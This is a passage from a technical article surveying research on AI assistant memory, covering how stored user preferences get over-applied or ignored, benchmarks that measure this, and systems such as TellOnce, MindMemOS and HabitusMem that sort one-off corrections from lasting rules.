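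Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memory in 39% of comparisons and the one without in 42%, and saw little difference in the rest. With a prompt to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. People preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro without memory by about two to one, but preferred GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 with it. The researchers selected the pairs in which memory made the largest difference, so these results are weak evidence about requests where memory changes hardly anything.

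Automatic evaluators chose the answer with memory more often than participants did. Among the 291 pairs with a strong preference, participants chose it 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 acting as judge and 81% for a reward model, which scores answers and can guide a model's training. Training an assistant on such scores could make it use memories more than people want.

The study's alternative is a reward model trained on the participants' choices. It compares two answers on features such as the relevance of the memories and whether the answer assumes too much about the user. It predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. There was little room to do better, since participants who repeated their strong judgements three days later made the same choice only 74% of the time. However, the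 two most influential features were the number of headings and the length of the answer, so the model partly learned general preferences about presentation. A three-bullet rule affects one of these features because it shortens answers.

### The preference is always supplied

None of these four tests measures whether a preference should have been stored. Pulipaka and colleagues take the memories as given, and Feng and colleagues supply the preferences. The memory systems in *OP-Bench* build their own stores from dialogues, but the benchmark scores only the answers.

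Suppose RPEval paired the preference "User prefers answers in three bullets" with the request "Summarise this article". The correct treatment might well be to let the preference dominate, and a model that wrote three bullets would get full marks for following a rule the user never held. The tests show that models over-apply true preferences, but they don't measure how much further a false one would spread. Even a careful model, though, has less reason to limit where it applies a rule that has lost its original condition.

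### Models also ignore what they have stored

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) found that models often don't follow stored rules. A wrong memory therefore may not affect every answer it reaches. The study ran two separate tests for each of 1,000 preferences. The Know test asks for the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test sets a task that the preference should influence, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. A system passes the Act test if its answer reflects the preference better than the same model's answer without memory.

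They tried 16 systems and three ways of expressing each preference: stating it outright, mentioning it in passing, or leaving the system to infer it. The main measure is the utilisation rate:

utilisation rate = preferences passing both tests / preferences passing the Know test

GPT-4o recalled 99% of the preferences stated outright but acted on only 38% of those it recalled. Across all three ways of expressing preferences, the best systems acted on at most about two thirds. Adding the memory system Mem0 to the smaller GPT-4o-mini raised its rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. Systems acted least often on preferences related to health and therapy. The scoring may overstate these failures, because a system fails the Act test if the answer without memory was already just as suitable. *TellOnce* reports that coding agents also break preferences they have stored.

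To find the cause, Feng, Ma and Chersoni examined 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation, which fixed 31% of the failures, so retrieval had caused those. Stating the preference in plain words fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model did not act on the preference even when it was stated plainly.

### Why both findings can be true

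The tests of over-application mostly ask whether a model leaves a preference alone when it should, and the Act test asks whether the model uses one when it should. A model with poor judgement about relevance can fail both ways. Pulipaka and colleagues measured both with the same models, using 100 further cases in which a memory was helpful:

| Model | Irrelevant memory distorted the answer | Failed to make full use of helpful memories |
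|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 4% |

The columns are scored differently, so the rows are more informative than a comparison between columns. Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both. Across all 18 models, those with less distortion tended to miss more helpful memories, but the correlation was weak (−0.38). So a model that makes fewer errors of one kind doesn't necessarily make more of the other, although a similarity threshold largely trades one for the other.

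Models probably also apply format rules more readily than facts about the user. To apply a stored peanut allergy when asked for a Thai dish, a model has to connect it to the fact that pad thai usually contains peanuts. A rule like "three bullets" needs no such step because it already describes the answer. If this is right, the same assistant could fail to apply the allergy and still shorten the mortgage comparison. The studies did not compare the two kinds of memory directly, but this explanation fits Cahyono's finding that one line about short answers changed all five models' advice.

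### Whether a wrong rule sustains itself

A stored rule can also affect the evidence that might correct it. Once the assistant applies the three-bullet note, it stops writing the long answers that might show the user what is missing. If the assistant takes silence as consent, every short answer the user doesn't object to seems to confirm the rule. This is an inference from how such systems work, not an experimental result.

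Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose that after the complaint about the slide, the probability that the user wants short answers everywhere is 0.5. Users with this wish accept a short answer without comment 95% of the time. The assistant assumes that users without it would accept only 50% of the time. After four silent acceptances, it calculates:

(0.5 × 0.95⁴) / (0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.93

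But if users without this preference can't see what the short answers leave out, they may also accept 95% of them. Acceptance is then equally likely whether or not a user has the preference, so the probability that the user has it should stay at 0.5 after four acceptances or four hundred. The assistant has instead become nearly certain, even though the acceptances gave it no evidence either way.

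*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives this reasoning some indirect support. Its participants often preferred the answer without memory, but they saw both answers side by side, whereas in ordinary use they would have seen only one. The study did not track how preferences develop over longer periods.

The loop requires a system that learns from acceptance, and many memory systems don't. A note in a file, for example, stays there whatever the user does. A background process that reads past chats is more likely to produce the loop, although the recent-chats section that Rehberger obtained from ChatGPT contained only the user's messages, and a user who accepts an answer without replying leaves nothing to read. Models also neglect stored rules, which weakens the loop because the user can compare an occasional full-length answer with the others. Even a complaint may not end the loop, because a cautious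 system could treat a request for more detail on the mortgages as a one-off correction and keep the rule.

### What preference benchmarks do not score

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works in a June 2026 survey and found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or removing it. They write that benchmarks for personalisation "treat write policy and consent as out of scope". The write policy determines what the system stores, and consent concerns whether the user agreed. Both come before the stage where RPEval and *PersistBench* begin.

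Ding and colleagues object to how the benchmarks divide the work, not to the individual benchmarks, many of which they consider excellent within their limits. They say no group of benchmarks makes a system store information, act on it and recover from a bad memory in a single test, so damage that builds up slowly can go unnoticed. They cite a study in which memories that a model repeatedly consolidated were useful at first but eventually left the system worse off than it would have been with no memory.

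A fuller test of the slide remark would record what the user meant by "cut it to three bullets", let the assistant decide whether to store anything, and ask about mortgages many conversations later. An assistant that stored nothing and one that stored the rule but happened to ignore it could give the same good answer. The test would also have to score what the assistant wrote to memory to distinguish them before the second assistant followed its rule on another question.

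## How an assistant can sort corrections before storing them

If an assistant never stores "User prefers answers in three bullets", it can't later apply that note to a mortgage comparison. The simplest way to keep such notes out of memory is to tell the model what not to store. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant whose planning model also records users' stated preferences. Its prompt excludes requests for a single occasion, such as "no salt this time", and allows prohibitions to be recorded only if they are standing ones. *Jarvis* likewise keeps "only sixty tonight" out of the user's profile.

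The words "this time" and "tonight" make these cases easy. *TellOnce* describes a more detailed procedure and tests several of its steps separately.

### From remark to rule in TellOnce

TellOnce is an add-on for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and it doesn't change the agent's model. A separate component, the learner, uses a language model to read the user's messages in the background and maintain a library of rules.

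The learner first checks the latest message in isolation for any signal that the user wants the agent to work differently. "Looks good" contains none, so the library stays as it is. The learner treats doubtful cases as signals because later steps can still reject them.

The learner then reads roughly the last 10,000 characters of the session to work out what the message refers to. It notes what the user rejects, what the user still accepts and what the agent might do differently in future, and it must support these notes with exact quotations from the user's message. The rest of the conversation may help explain the message, but it can't be the source of a rule. For example, if the agent had written "short slides are best", the learner could not record that as the user's preference.

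Next, the learner determines whether the requirement should last and where it applies. For example, a user might restrict dependencies, the packages of outside code that a program needs. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the whole project, even if the user says it only once. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no rule because it applies to a single piece of restructuring. If it is unclear what a message refers to, the learner retrieves up to five passages from the same session and tries once more. If the behaviour or its scope is still unclear, it stores no rule.

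Finally, the learner compares the correction with the existing library of rules. It can keep, revise, replace or split a rule, add a new one, or defer or reject the change. Suppose the library contains a rule to answer concisely. "Be detailed this time" affects only the current task, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" changes the rule. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies, and the learner may remove a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. Each rule includes its scope, conditions, exceptions and supporting feedback, so it keeps a record of where it came from, which the memory "User prefers answers in three bullets" has lost.

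Under this procedure, "Skip the tests here, this script gets deleted tomorrow" should not create a rule, because the developer limited it to one script. "Too long, cut it to three bullets" is harder to sort because the user doesn't say how long or how widely the request applies, so the learner would probably detect a signal but store nothing.

A user whose company allows only three bullets per slide might never get a rule, even after typing "cut it to three bullets" every Monday, if they don't explain why. The learner in *TellOnce* searches only the current session for context, and the paper describes no way to keep unresolved corrections until there is more evidence. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an optional learning step that, like the one in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, gathers evidence over several sessions and could eventually pick up this preference.

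### How TellOnce enforces its rules

After storing a rule, TellOnce tries to prepare a check for it. A program can count the words if the rule sets a word limit, but a rule such as "in this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed" requires a language model to compare the file before and after the edit. The system writes three to nine test cases for each check, and a second model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. If the labels don't match those answers, the system can revise the check up to three times. A clear rule without a reliable check still goes to the agent as guidance, while an ambiguous rule stays inactive.

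In a later task, the system selects the rules whose scope and conditions fit, and reminds the agent that the user's current instructions take precedence. It can check a proposed action before the agent carries it out, a file after the agent produces it, and the reply before the user sees it. It can block an action or ask for up to three revisions. When it lacks the evidence to judge whether a rule was followed, it records "unknown" and doesn't count the rule as satisfied.

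Enforcement also makes sorting errors more harmful. An ordinary agent might ignore "User does not want tests" while changing the refund code. If TellOnce had stored the same rule without its original limit, it could send the change back because it contained a test. The developer could override the rule by asking for tests, but would have to know to do so.

### The admission test

*TellOnce* tested whether the learner stores the right corrections. It took 24 behaviours that recurred in logs of past corrections and expressed each one in eight framings, which gave 192 instructions. The framing determined the correct answer. Five framings called for a lasting rule, two limited the instruction to the current task, and one asked for a reusable behaviour but left unclear what should trigger it. The learner's prompt had been developed on 64 other examples.

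| Kind of instruction | Correct response | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to the current task | Store nothing | 48 of 48 |
| Reusable, but with an unclear trigger | Defer | 24 of 24 |
| Lasting | Store a rule | 113 of 120 |

The learner wrongly stored none of the 72 instructions in the first two rows. Its only errors in this part of the test were failures to store seven lasting preferences. The stored text was slightly less reliable than the decision to store. Two independent judges agreed that the text preserved the behaviour, scope and trigger for 105 of the 120 lasting instructions, so about one in eight was either not stored or stored incompletely.

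The result also depended on the model. An answer counted as correct only if the decision, scope and trigger were all right. Gemma 4 31B scored 175 out of 192, GPT-5.6 Luna 173 and Claude Haiku 4.5 160. Claude Haiku 4.5 deferred only 18 of the 24 instructions with an unclear trigger. In the paper's main experiments, a different model, GPT-6 Luna, did the learning and wrote the rules.

A perfect score on 48 instructions doesn't rule out a small error rate. If the 48 had been independent, a learner that wrongly stored 6% of one-off instructions would have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. The instructions came from 24 behaviours, so they were not fully independent, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

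### Remarks without cues

A more serious limitation is that the researchers had to write instructions whose duration was clear so that they could fix the labels in advance. Even the 24 deferred instructions expressed a reusable behaviour and lacked only a trigger. None of the three groups contains a remark like "Too long, cut it to three bullets", which could be either a one-off correction or a lasting preference. In the earlier calculation, such a remark left the probability of a lasting wish at 0.5. No label written in advance could be correct for every user who might type it. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguous or context-dependent corrections may be hard to interpret reliably.

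Messages from real users are harder to label, even for people. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, gave annotators a remark, a memory that an assistant might derive from it, and a later situation. The annotators chose whether the assistant should store the memory, use it only in its original context, check it against an outside source or ask the user. Two annotators agreed on 94% of 70 items the researchers wrote, while two others agreed on 74% of 35 items based on messages from public chatbot conversations. A score above 90% on constructed instructions is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant would handle real users' messages.

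Li and colleagues also tested four models on the 70 written items, of which 18 deserved storing and 52 did not. The table gives error counts calculated from the published rates. In the first condition, the model named its choice. In the second, it had to call one of four tools, including one that writes to memory.

| Model | Wrongly stored when naming a choice (of 52) | Wrongly stored when calling a tool (of 52) | Lasting items missed when calling a tool (of 18) |
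|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 4 | 15 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 12 | 34 | 11 |

Three of the four models stored more unwanted memories when they had a memory tool, and the fourth stored fewer but missed nearly all the lasting corrections. The two prompts differed in wording, so the tool may not explain the whole change. But products such as ChatGPT have used a memory tool, and a model that can label a remark as temporary may still store it when it has such a tool. The models also had an advantage over an assistant that sorts corrections as they arrive, because they could see the later situation.

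The share of remarks that deserve storing matters too. In the *TellOnce* test, 120 of the 192 instructions, or 62.5%, called for a rule. Annotators gave that label to only 7 of the 36 items from real conversations that Li and colleagues kept, or 19%, and marked 21 as useful only in their original context. Suppose a learner stores 94% of lasting corrections and wrongly stores 6% of the rest. If p is the share of corrections that are lasting, the share of its rules that are wrong is:

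0.06(1 − p) / [0.94p + 0.06(1 − p)]

About 4% of the stored rules would be wrong if p were 62.5%, and about 21% if p were 19%. The 19% is only a rough guide, because the real messages included facts and requests as well as corrections, but the same learner could store a much larger share of wrong rules in daily use than in the test.

### Whether the stored rules change later work

A correctly sorted rule is useful only if the agent follows it, and this is what most of the experiments in *TellOnce* measure. For a first diagnostic, the researchers used two months of one person's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which an agent had violated one of the user's corrections and turned 19 of them into new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent followed the user's preferences. The task prompts did not mention the preferences. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of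 memory:

| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents violated 57.5% of the checks. In one paraphrased example, the user complained, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Mem0 stored this as a preference for removing debug files before a coding task ends. An agent could retrieve this sentence, repeat it in its plan and still leave the files behind. The version with checks inspected the folder at the end of the task.

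The diagnostic doesn't cover one-off corrections because the researchers deliberately chose only preferences that caused recurring friction. They describe the percentages as specific to this one user.

The main experiments used simulated users, each played by a language model with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. During a learning phase, the simulated user could correct the agent once per question. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections. The ClawArena tasks involve multiple steps in a workspace of files, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table shows the share of test questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference, averaged over three simulated users. PGMem is the strongest competing memory system. In the column "Rules as text", the agent receives everything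 TellOnce learned, but without the selection and the checks.

| Benchmark and agent | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
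| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six settings, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method's. On MemoryArena, the wording of the rules accounted for most of the improvement for two of the three agents. On ClawArena, the checks contributed more, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did barely better with the same rules given as text than it did with PGMem.

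However, these results do not show that TellOnce can distinguish a one-off correction from a lasting preference. When a simulated user's feedback mixed remarks about the task with preferences, the researchers passed only the sentences that expressed preferences to the memory systems. This made the comparison fair by giving every system the same kind of input, but it also meant that the feedback had already been sorted. A system that stored every sentence it received would rarely have made the kind of mistake that spoils the mortgage comparison.

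The scoring would have missed many such mistakes anyway, because it counts only failures to follow an applicable preference. An agent that also followed the preference where it did not apply would lose nothing on this measure. It might lose points on the task itself, but the stable task scores suggest that gross over-application was rare. A separate test of rule selection addresses the question more directly. With 47 rules in the library, 85% of the rules the system selected were relevant to the task. With 497 rules, only 70% were, and the system also missed 20% of the relevant ones. The agent can still reject a selected rule after seeing its conditions, but a long-term user's library would give it more irrelevant rules to reject.

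The simulated users are a further weakness. To validate the method, the researchers compared it with 357 real corrections by five AI researchers and 433 moments when those five made none. The simulator was good at predicting whether the person would correct the agent, and it recovered 95% of the real corrections. But in only 66.8% of cases did its feedback express the preference that annotators had identified behind the correction. In the other third, the simulated user complained at the right moment about something else, or about the right thing in a way that pointed to a different rule. The main experiments used other profiles, but the same problem probably makes simulated corrections easier or harder to learn from than real ones in ways nobody has measured.

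TellOnce had to do more of the sorting in an experiment on SWE-Together, a set of programming tasks. A simulated user supplied missing information, clarified requirements and pointed out faults, so much of the feedback concerned only the current task. After learning from 60 tasks, the agents scored slightly higher on the first version they delivered for 49 new tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 36.4 to 38.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 37.0 to 38.6. The paper does not report how many task-specific remarks TellOnce stored by mistake, but any it did store evidently didn't outweigh the useful ones.

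The researchers also tested how the learner updates existing rules, using 16 corrections from three users' real logs. It chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, and in 13 of those it also identified the right rule to change. Most errors occurred when several rules were closely related. Performance stayed between 13 and 15 out of 16 as the library grew from 2 to 497 rules. The cases covered restatements, refinements, replacements, bundled corrections and new requirements, but not temporary exceptions. The test therefore may not show what happens when the user with the company rule asks for "five bullets on this slide".

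### A middle category for corrections with conditions

*MindMemOS* sorts corrections by how long and how widely they apply. After a session, it groups the conversation into rounds, looks for places where the user corrected the agent's output, and assigns each correction to one of three categories:

| Category | What the system stores | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-temporary | No new lasting memory | "Cut this one to three bullets, the template is cramped" |
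| Scenario-specific | A memory with explicit conditions | "Our company allows three bullets on a slide" |
| Long-term | A memory that applies in general | "I read everything on my phone, so always keep it short" |

The middle category suits the company rule, which an assistant should store together with its condition. TellOnce achieves something similar by recording a scope for every rule. It also has an explicit way to defer an unclear correction, whereas MindMemOS describes only the three categories. MindMemOS would have to put the bare slide remark into one of them, although it can still leave its memory unchanged.

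The evidence for this step is a single case. In a benchmark question, the system must choose which invitation a woman with a free Saturday afternoon would accept if she wants company without draining herself. She can browse a thrift shop with a friend and leave whenever she likes, or spend the afternoon playing board games with two or three friends. The system first chose the board games. After the feedback step, it retrieved more specific memories about her dislike of fixed group plans and chose the thrift shop. One new memory applied only when the assistant helped her explain her plans to friends. The MindMemOS team states that this one case doesn't establish a general gain. The case also includes no correction meant only for the current task, so it doesn't test whether the system would leave such a correction out of memory.

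The team tested consolidation more thoroughly, but on a benchmark where each fact has a later, contradictory version and the later one is always right. Consolidation raised accuracy from 37.7% to 45.9% with GPT-4o-mini and from 54.5% to 58.5% with GPT-5-mini. If an assistant treated preferences the same way, a one-off exception could overwrite a lasting rule, so the sorting step has to identify the exception first.

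### Postponing the decision

TellOnce and MindMemOS decide what a correction means soon after the user makes it. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, instead keep the raw log of conversations and interpret it afresh for each request. A language model called the writer reads the log together with the new request and produces a short list of records for the agent that will answer. Each record has four fields:

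- **Claim:** what the user prefers, needs or has said
- **Evidence:** the messages that support the claim
- **Scope:** the situations to which it applies
- **Status:** whether it is active, replaced by a later preference, or withdrawn by the user

In one example, a user specifies the quantity of oat milk for a single order. The record includes the quantity but limits it to that delivery, so it shouldn't affect later orders. The writer also leaves out records that are irrelevant to the request, so the mortgage question might produce no record of the slide.

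The main advantage of keeping the original exchange in a log is that a mistake about a one-off correction doesn't become permanent. If the assistant misreads "cut it to three bullets" today, the exchange is still there tomorrow, along with any later complaints. But the words are still ambiguous, and the assistant has to guess what they mean every time.

The method also has practical limits. A long log won't fit into the writer's input, and on one benchmark the system kept only the first 32,000 characters of each history. It would miss any lasting preference the user stated after that point. Writing the records for 5,000 requests took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 17 seconds per request, although the system can reuse the records if neither the log nor the request has changed.

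Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two agents, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what suits a particular user. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering a delivery, and the agent attempted each task four times. The table compares HabitusMem with the best competing memory system in each case, a version of HabitusMem whose writer produced plain bullets without the evidence, scope and status fields, and an agent that read the history directly.

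| | PersonaMem-v2 accuracy (Qwen / DeepSeek) | VitaBench tasks solved in all four attempts (Qwen / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing memory system | 48.9% / 43.8% | 10.0% / 9.3% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% / 48.4% | 13.1% / 12.8% |
| HabitusMem, plain bullets | 52.4% / 46.5% | 17.3% / 13.6% |
| Full history | 56.9% / 52–53% | 13.0% / 11.0% |

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems on both benchmarks, but the extra fields added only 1.3 and 1.9 points on the questions, and both agents solved more tasks consistently with the plain bullets. Most of the improvement on the questions came from training the writer to select what each request needs. When the researchers gave the trained writer an unrelated request instead, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%.

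The benchmarks don't isolate scope, so the researchers also built small probes for it. In ten of them, the user had a preference that held only with their partner, then asked for a suggestion for themselves alone. The writer recorded the condition every time. The Qwen agent answered all ten correctly with these records and seven with plain bullets. The DeepSeek agent answered only two correctly, even though its records also contained the condition. In ten further probes, the user had withdrawn a preference. One agent respected this once and the other twice, although the records marked the preference as withdrawn. Storing the scope makes it possible for an agent to respect it, but an agent that reads its records poorly may still ignore it.

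In these probes, too, the user had stated the condition. The training data was little help to the writer with unstated conditions. In each direct-writing example, the researchers built one record from the benchmark's annotations, and all of these records had the scope "always". The writer could learn narrower scopes only from records that other models had written, and the researchers checked the format of those records but not their content.

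### Lasting preferences that models fail to store

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests memory at a much larger scale, with 50,961 generated sessions in which reviewers checked what a model should have stored, changed and retrieved. The benchmark has no separate score for one-off corrections, but it distinguishes reusable ways of working with a user from records of particular events and directly measures the opposite error.

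That error was very common. On average, open-weight models stored only 15% of the entries in the reference memory, and proprietary models stored 18%. About 54% of what the open-weight models stored matched the reference, compared with 61% for the proprietary models. These figures cover facts and events as well as preferences, so they can't be compared with the 113 of 120 lasting instructions that TellOnce stored. But they suggest that models reading ordinary sessions leave out far more than they wrongly keep, and that a stricter filter would be the wrong first fix for many of them.

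On a score that penalizes both missed and unwanted entries, the models averaged about 50% for the agent's role and its ways of working with the user, 25% for facts and 16% for events. An assistant with this pattern is more likely to record "use three bullets" than the occasion when the user asked for it, and would then lack the evidence HabitusMem uses to judge scope.

Tao and colleagues also gave the models a correct memory and asked them to update it after a new session. Of the deletions the models made, 84% were wrong for open-weight models and 78% for proprietary ones. In MindMemOS, a one-off correction can trigger a deletion, so with a model this error-prone, "five bullets on this slide" could remove the company's rule without storing anything in its place.

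## When to ask the user, and how to undo a wrong rule

Sometimes an assistant can't tell from a correction whether it should last. If a user says of a slide, "Too long, cut it to three bullets", the assistant can store a rule, store nothing, or ask, "Should I do this on later slides too?" A clear answer would prevent it from storing a rule the user didn't want or missing one they did, but every question interrupts the user.

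### What a question is worth

Let p be the probability that the wish is lasting, b the benefit of storing a lasting wish, c the cost of storing a one-off correction, and k the cost of asking. If storing nothing counts as zero, the expected values of the other two options are:

storing: pb − (1 − p)c

asking: pb − k

The second expression assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the assistant then stores the rule only if the user wants it to last. Storing the rule is better than not storing it when p is greater than c/(b + c). Asking is best when k is less than both pb, the expected benefit lost by storing nothing, and (1 − p)c, the expected harm of storing the rule without asking.

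Suppose a correct rule saves the user four minutes of repeating the correction, while a wrong one makes them spend six minutes working out what is missing from short answers and asking again. With b = 4 and c = 6, an assistant that can't ask the user should store the rule only if p is above 0.6. The table includes 0.5 and 0.8, the probabilities we calculated earlier for one complaint and for a second complaint in a different task.

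| Probability that the wish is lasting | Best choice without asking | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Store nothing | 0.4 minutes |
| 0.5 | Store nothing | 2 minutes |
| 0.6 | Either | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.8 | Store | 1.2 minutes |
| 0.95 | Store | 0.3 minutes |

Most questions take far less than two minutes to answer. Under the formula, a question that takes 15 seconds is worth asking at any probability between about 0.06 and 0.96, so the assistant would ask after almost every correction. But the formula treats each question separately, and a user who has already answered ten that day may resent the eleventh.

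Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this burden with a "user-attention cost" that adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. In simulated customer-service work, limiting eight language models to between one and three questions lowered this measure by 36% to 73%. The models still earned 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. Those questions helped with the current task. A question about memory takes up the same attention but helps only later, so an assistant limited to three questions might reasonably ask none about memory.

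### When the answer is unreliable

Users may approve a rule without thinking about it, as Cursor's approval step showed. Suppose half of the users who meant a correction only once still click "yes". The value of asking falls to:

pb − ½(1 − p)c − k

At p = 0.5, the question is now worth asking only if it takes less than half a minute, down from two minutes. At p = 0.8, the limit falls from 1.2 minutes to 0.6.

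A user can also answer carefully and still be wrong. Someone who has just fixed one slide may say "yes, always" while thinking only of slides, or may not know what they will want next month. A question that offers "this slide, all slides or everything" would establish the scope more precisely than a yes-or-no question, but it takes longer to read. The formula has no term for scope, because it treats a wish as either lasting or not.

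Another omission is the possibility that the user will correct the mistake later. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for this in REVOIR, a method presented in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once and perhaps being corrected.

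On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR found that asking first often had no benefit. *Value of Information* (2026) makes a similar comparison for medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping.

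That argument against asking is weaker for memory, because a later correction is easy only if the user notices the problem. A user can see a wrong flight and change it. But when a stored preference for short answers made models leave out something critical, Cahyono found that most responses gave no sign of the omission. The simulated users in REVOIR's tests also answered according to their true intent, so the results don't show what happens when users answer carelessly.

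### Asking when the rule would next apply

An assistant can postpone the question until the rule would affect an answer. When the user asks about mortgages, "Do you want this in three bullets too?" is about something they need now, so they don't have to predict their future wishes. Li and colleagues tested decisions at this point in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, published in August 2026. The model already sees the later request when it chooses among the study's four options:

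| Option | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persist | Stores the memory | "I always prefer dark mode", when the user sets up a new workspace |
| Ephemeral | Uses it only in its original context | "Use APA for this report", when the user starts an unrelated report |
| Verify | Checks an outside source | A restaurant is open tonight, when the user plans a visit next month |
| Clarify | Asks the user | "Make it like last time", when several earlier documents could fit |

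Verifying and asking settle different doubts. A website can confirm opening hours, but only the user can say how widely a correction should apply.

The researchers wrote 140 cases and kept 70 for the test, ten in each of seven categories. Among the one-off corrections, the annotators marked eight cases as ephemeral and two as worth storing, and saw no need for a question in any of them. They would probably have marked the slide remark as ephemeral too, because under their guide local edits are ephemeral and doubtful cases get the weaker commitment. That label would be wrong for the user with the company rule. In the formula's terms, choosing the weaker commitment assumes that a wrong memory does much more harm than an unnecessary question or a lost preference. Li and colleagues state that they assumed this and did not measure it.

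In 12 of the 70 test cases, the model should have asked the user a question. The table shows how many of each model's questions came in those 12 cases, calculated from the published rates. In the first column, the model had only definitions of the four options. In the second, it also had five rules for choosing between them. In the third, it had to call a tool and received no rules.

| Model | Definitions only | With rules | With tools |
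|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 9 questions | 9 of 13 | 7 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 7 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Asked none | 1 of 1 | 1 of 8 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 | Asked none |

With the rules, the two Claude models asked most of the necessary questions and few others. With tools, about 70% of their questions were unnecessary. Gemma never asked and instead called the memory-writing tool 41 times. Overall accuracy also rose with the rules, from 63% to 86% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 81% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An assistant that can ask questions therefore needs instructions about when to ask them, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

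These results have several limits. Twelve cases are too few for precise comparisons. The categories also predicted much of the answer, since choosing the most common label in each case's category would have scored 80%. The five rules left out some that the annotators had used, such as how to handle conflicting instructions. Only two cases in the sample from real conversations called for a question. The four small models tested on that sample missed both in every condition, and Claude was not tested on it. The study recorded only the model's choice. Nobody answered the questions, and no system stored a memory or used it in a later task.

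### Letting users decide what to store

An assistant can learn general rules about what a user wants it to remember, instead of asking about each correction. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, June 2026) calls such a rule a memory policy. For example, a policy might be to keep a manager's final decisions but only a colleague's technical conclusions. The model that extracts memories receives the policy along with the conversation, and a separate step revises the policy after user feedback.

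The researchers tested this in five invented stories, each covering ten weeks of conversations with six people. Every week the assistant answered ten questions and received corrections. In one version the user also said what was worth remembering, while in the other the assistant had to infer this from the questions and corrections. On average, AdaMem answered 84.35% of questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for Mem0, and stored about 9% fewer memories. With a store containing only the information the user wanted, the assistant would have been able to answer about 96% correctly.

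The assistant learned the policies much better than it followed them. With explicit feedback, agreement between the learned policies and the user's wishes rose from 53% to 95% over the ten weeks. Yet when the assistant wrote new memories, it left out only 20% of the distractors, related facts that the user did not want kept. Without explicit feedback it left out 18%, and Mem0 left out 10% to 11%. AdaMem did keep more than 92% of the facts the user wanted, so the policies mainly reduced how often it forgot them.

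In a larger test with 20 stories, the advantage in accuracy shrank to 1.45 points, and the margin of error included zero. The test also covered facts, not corrections. But if the pattern carries over to corrections, an assistant told "don't keep edits to single slides" would probably still keep many of them.

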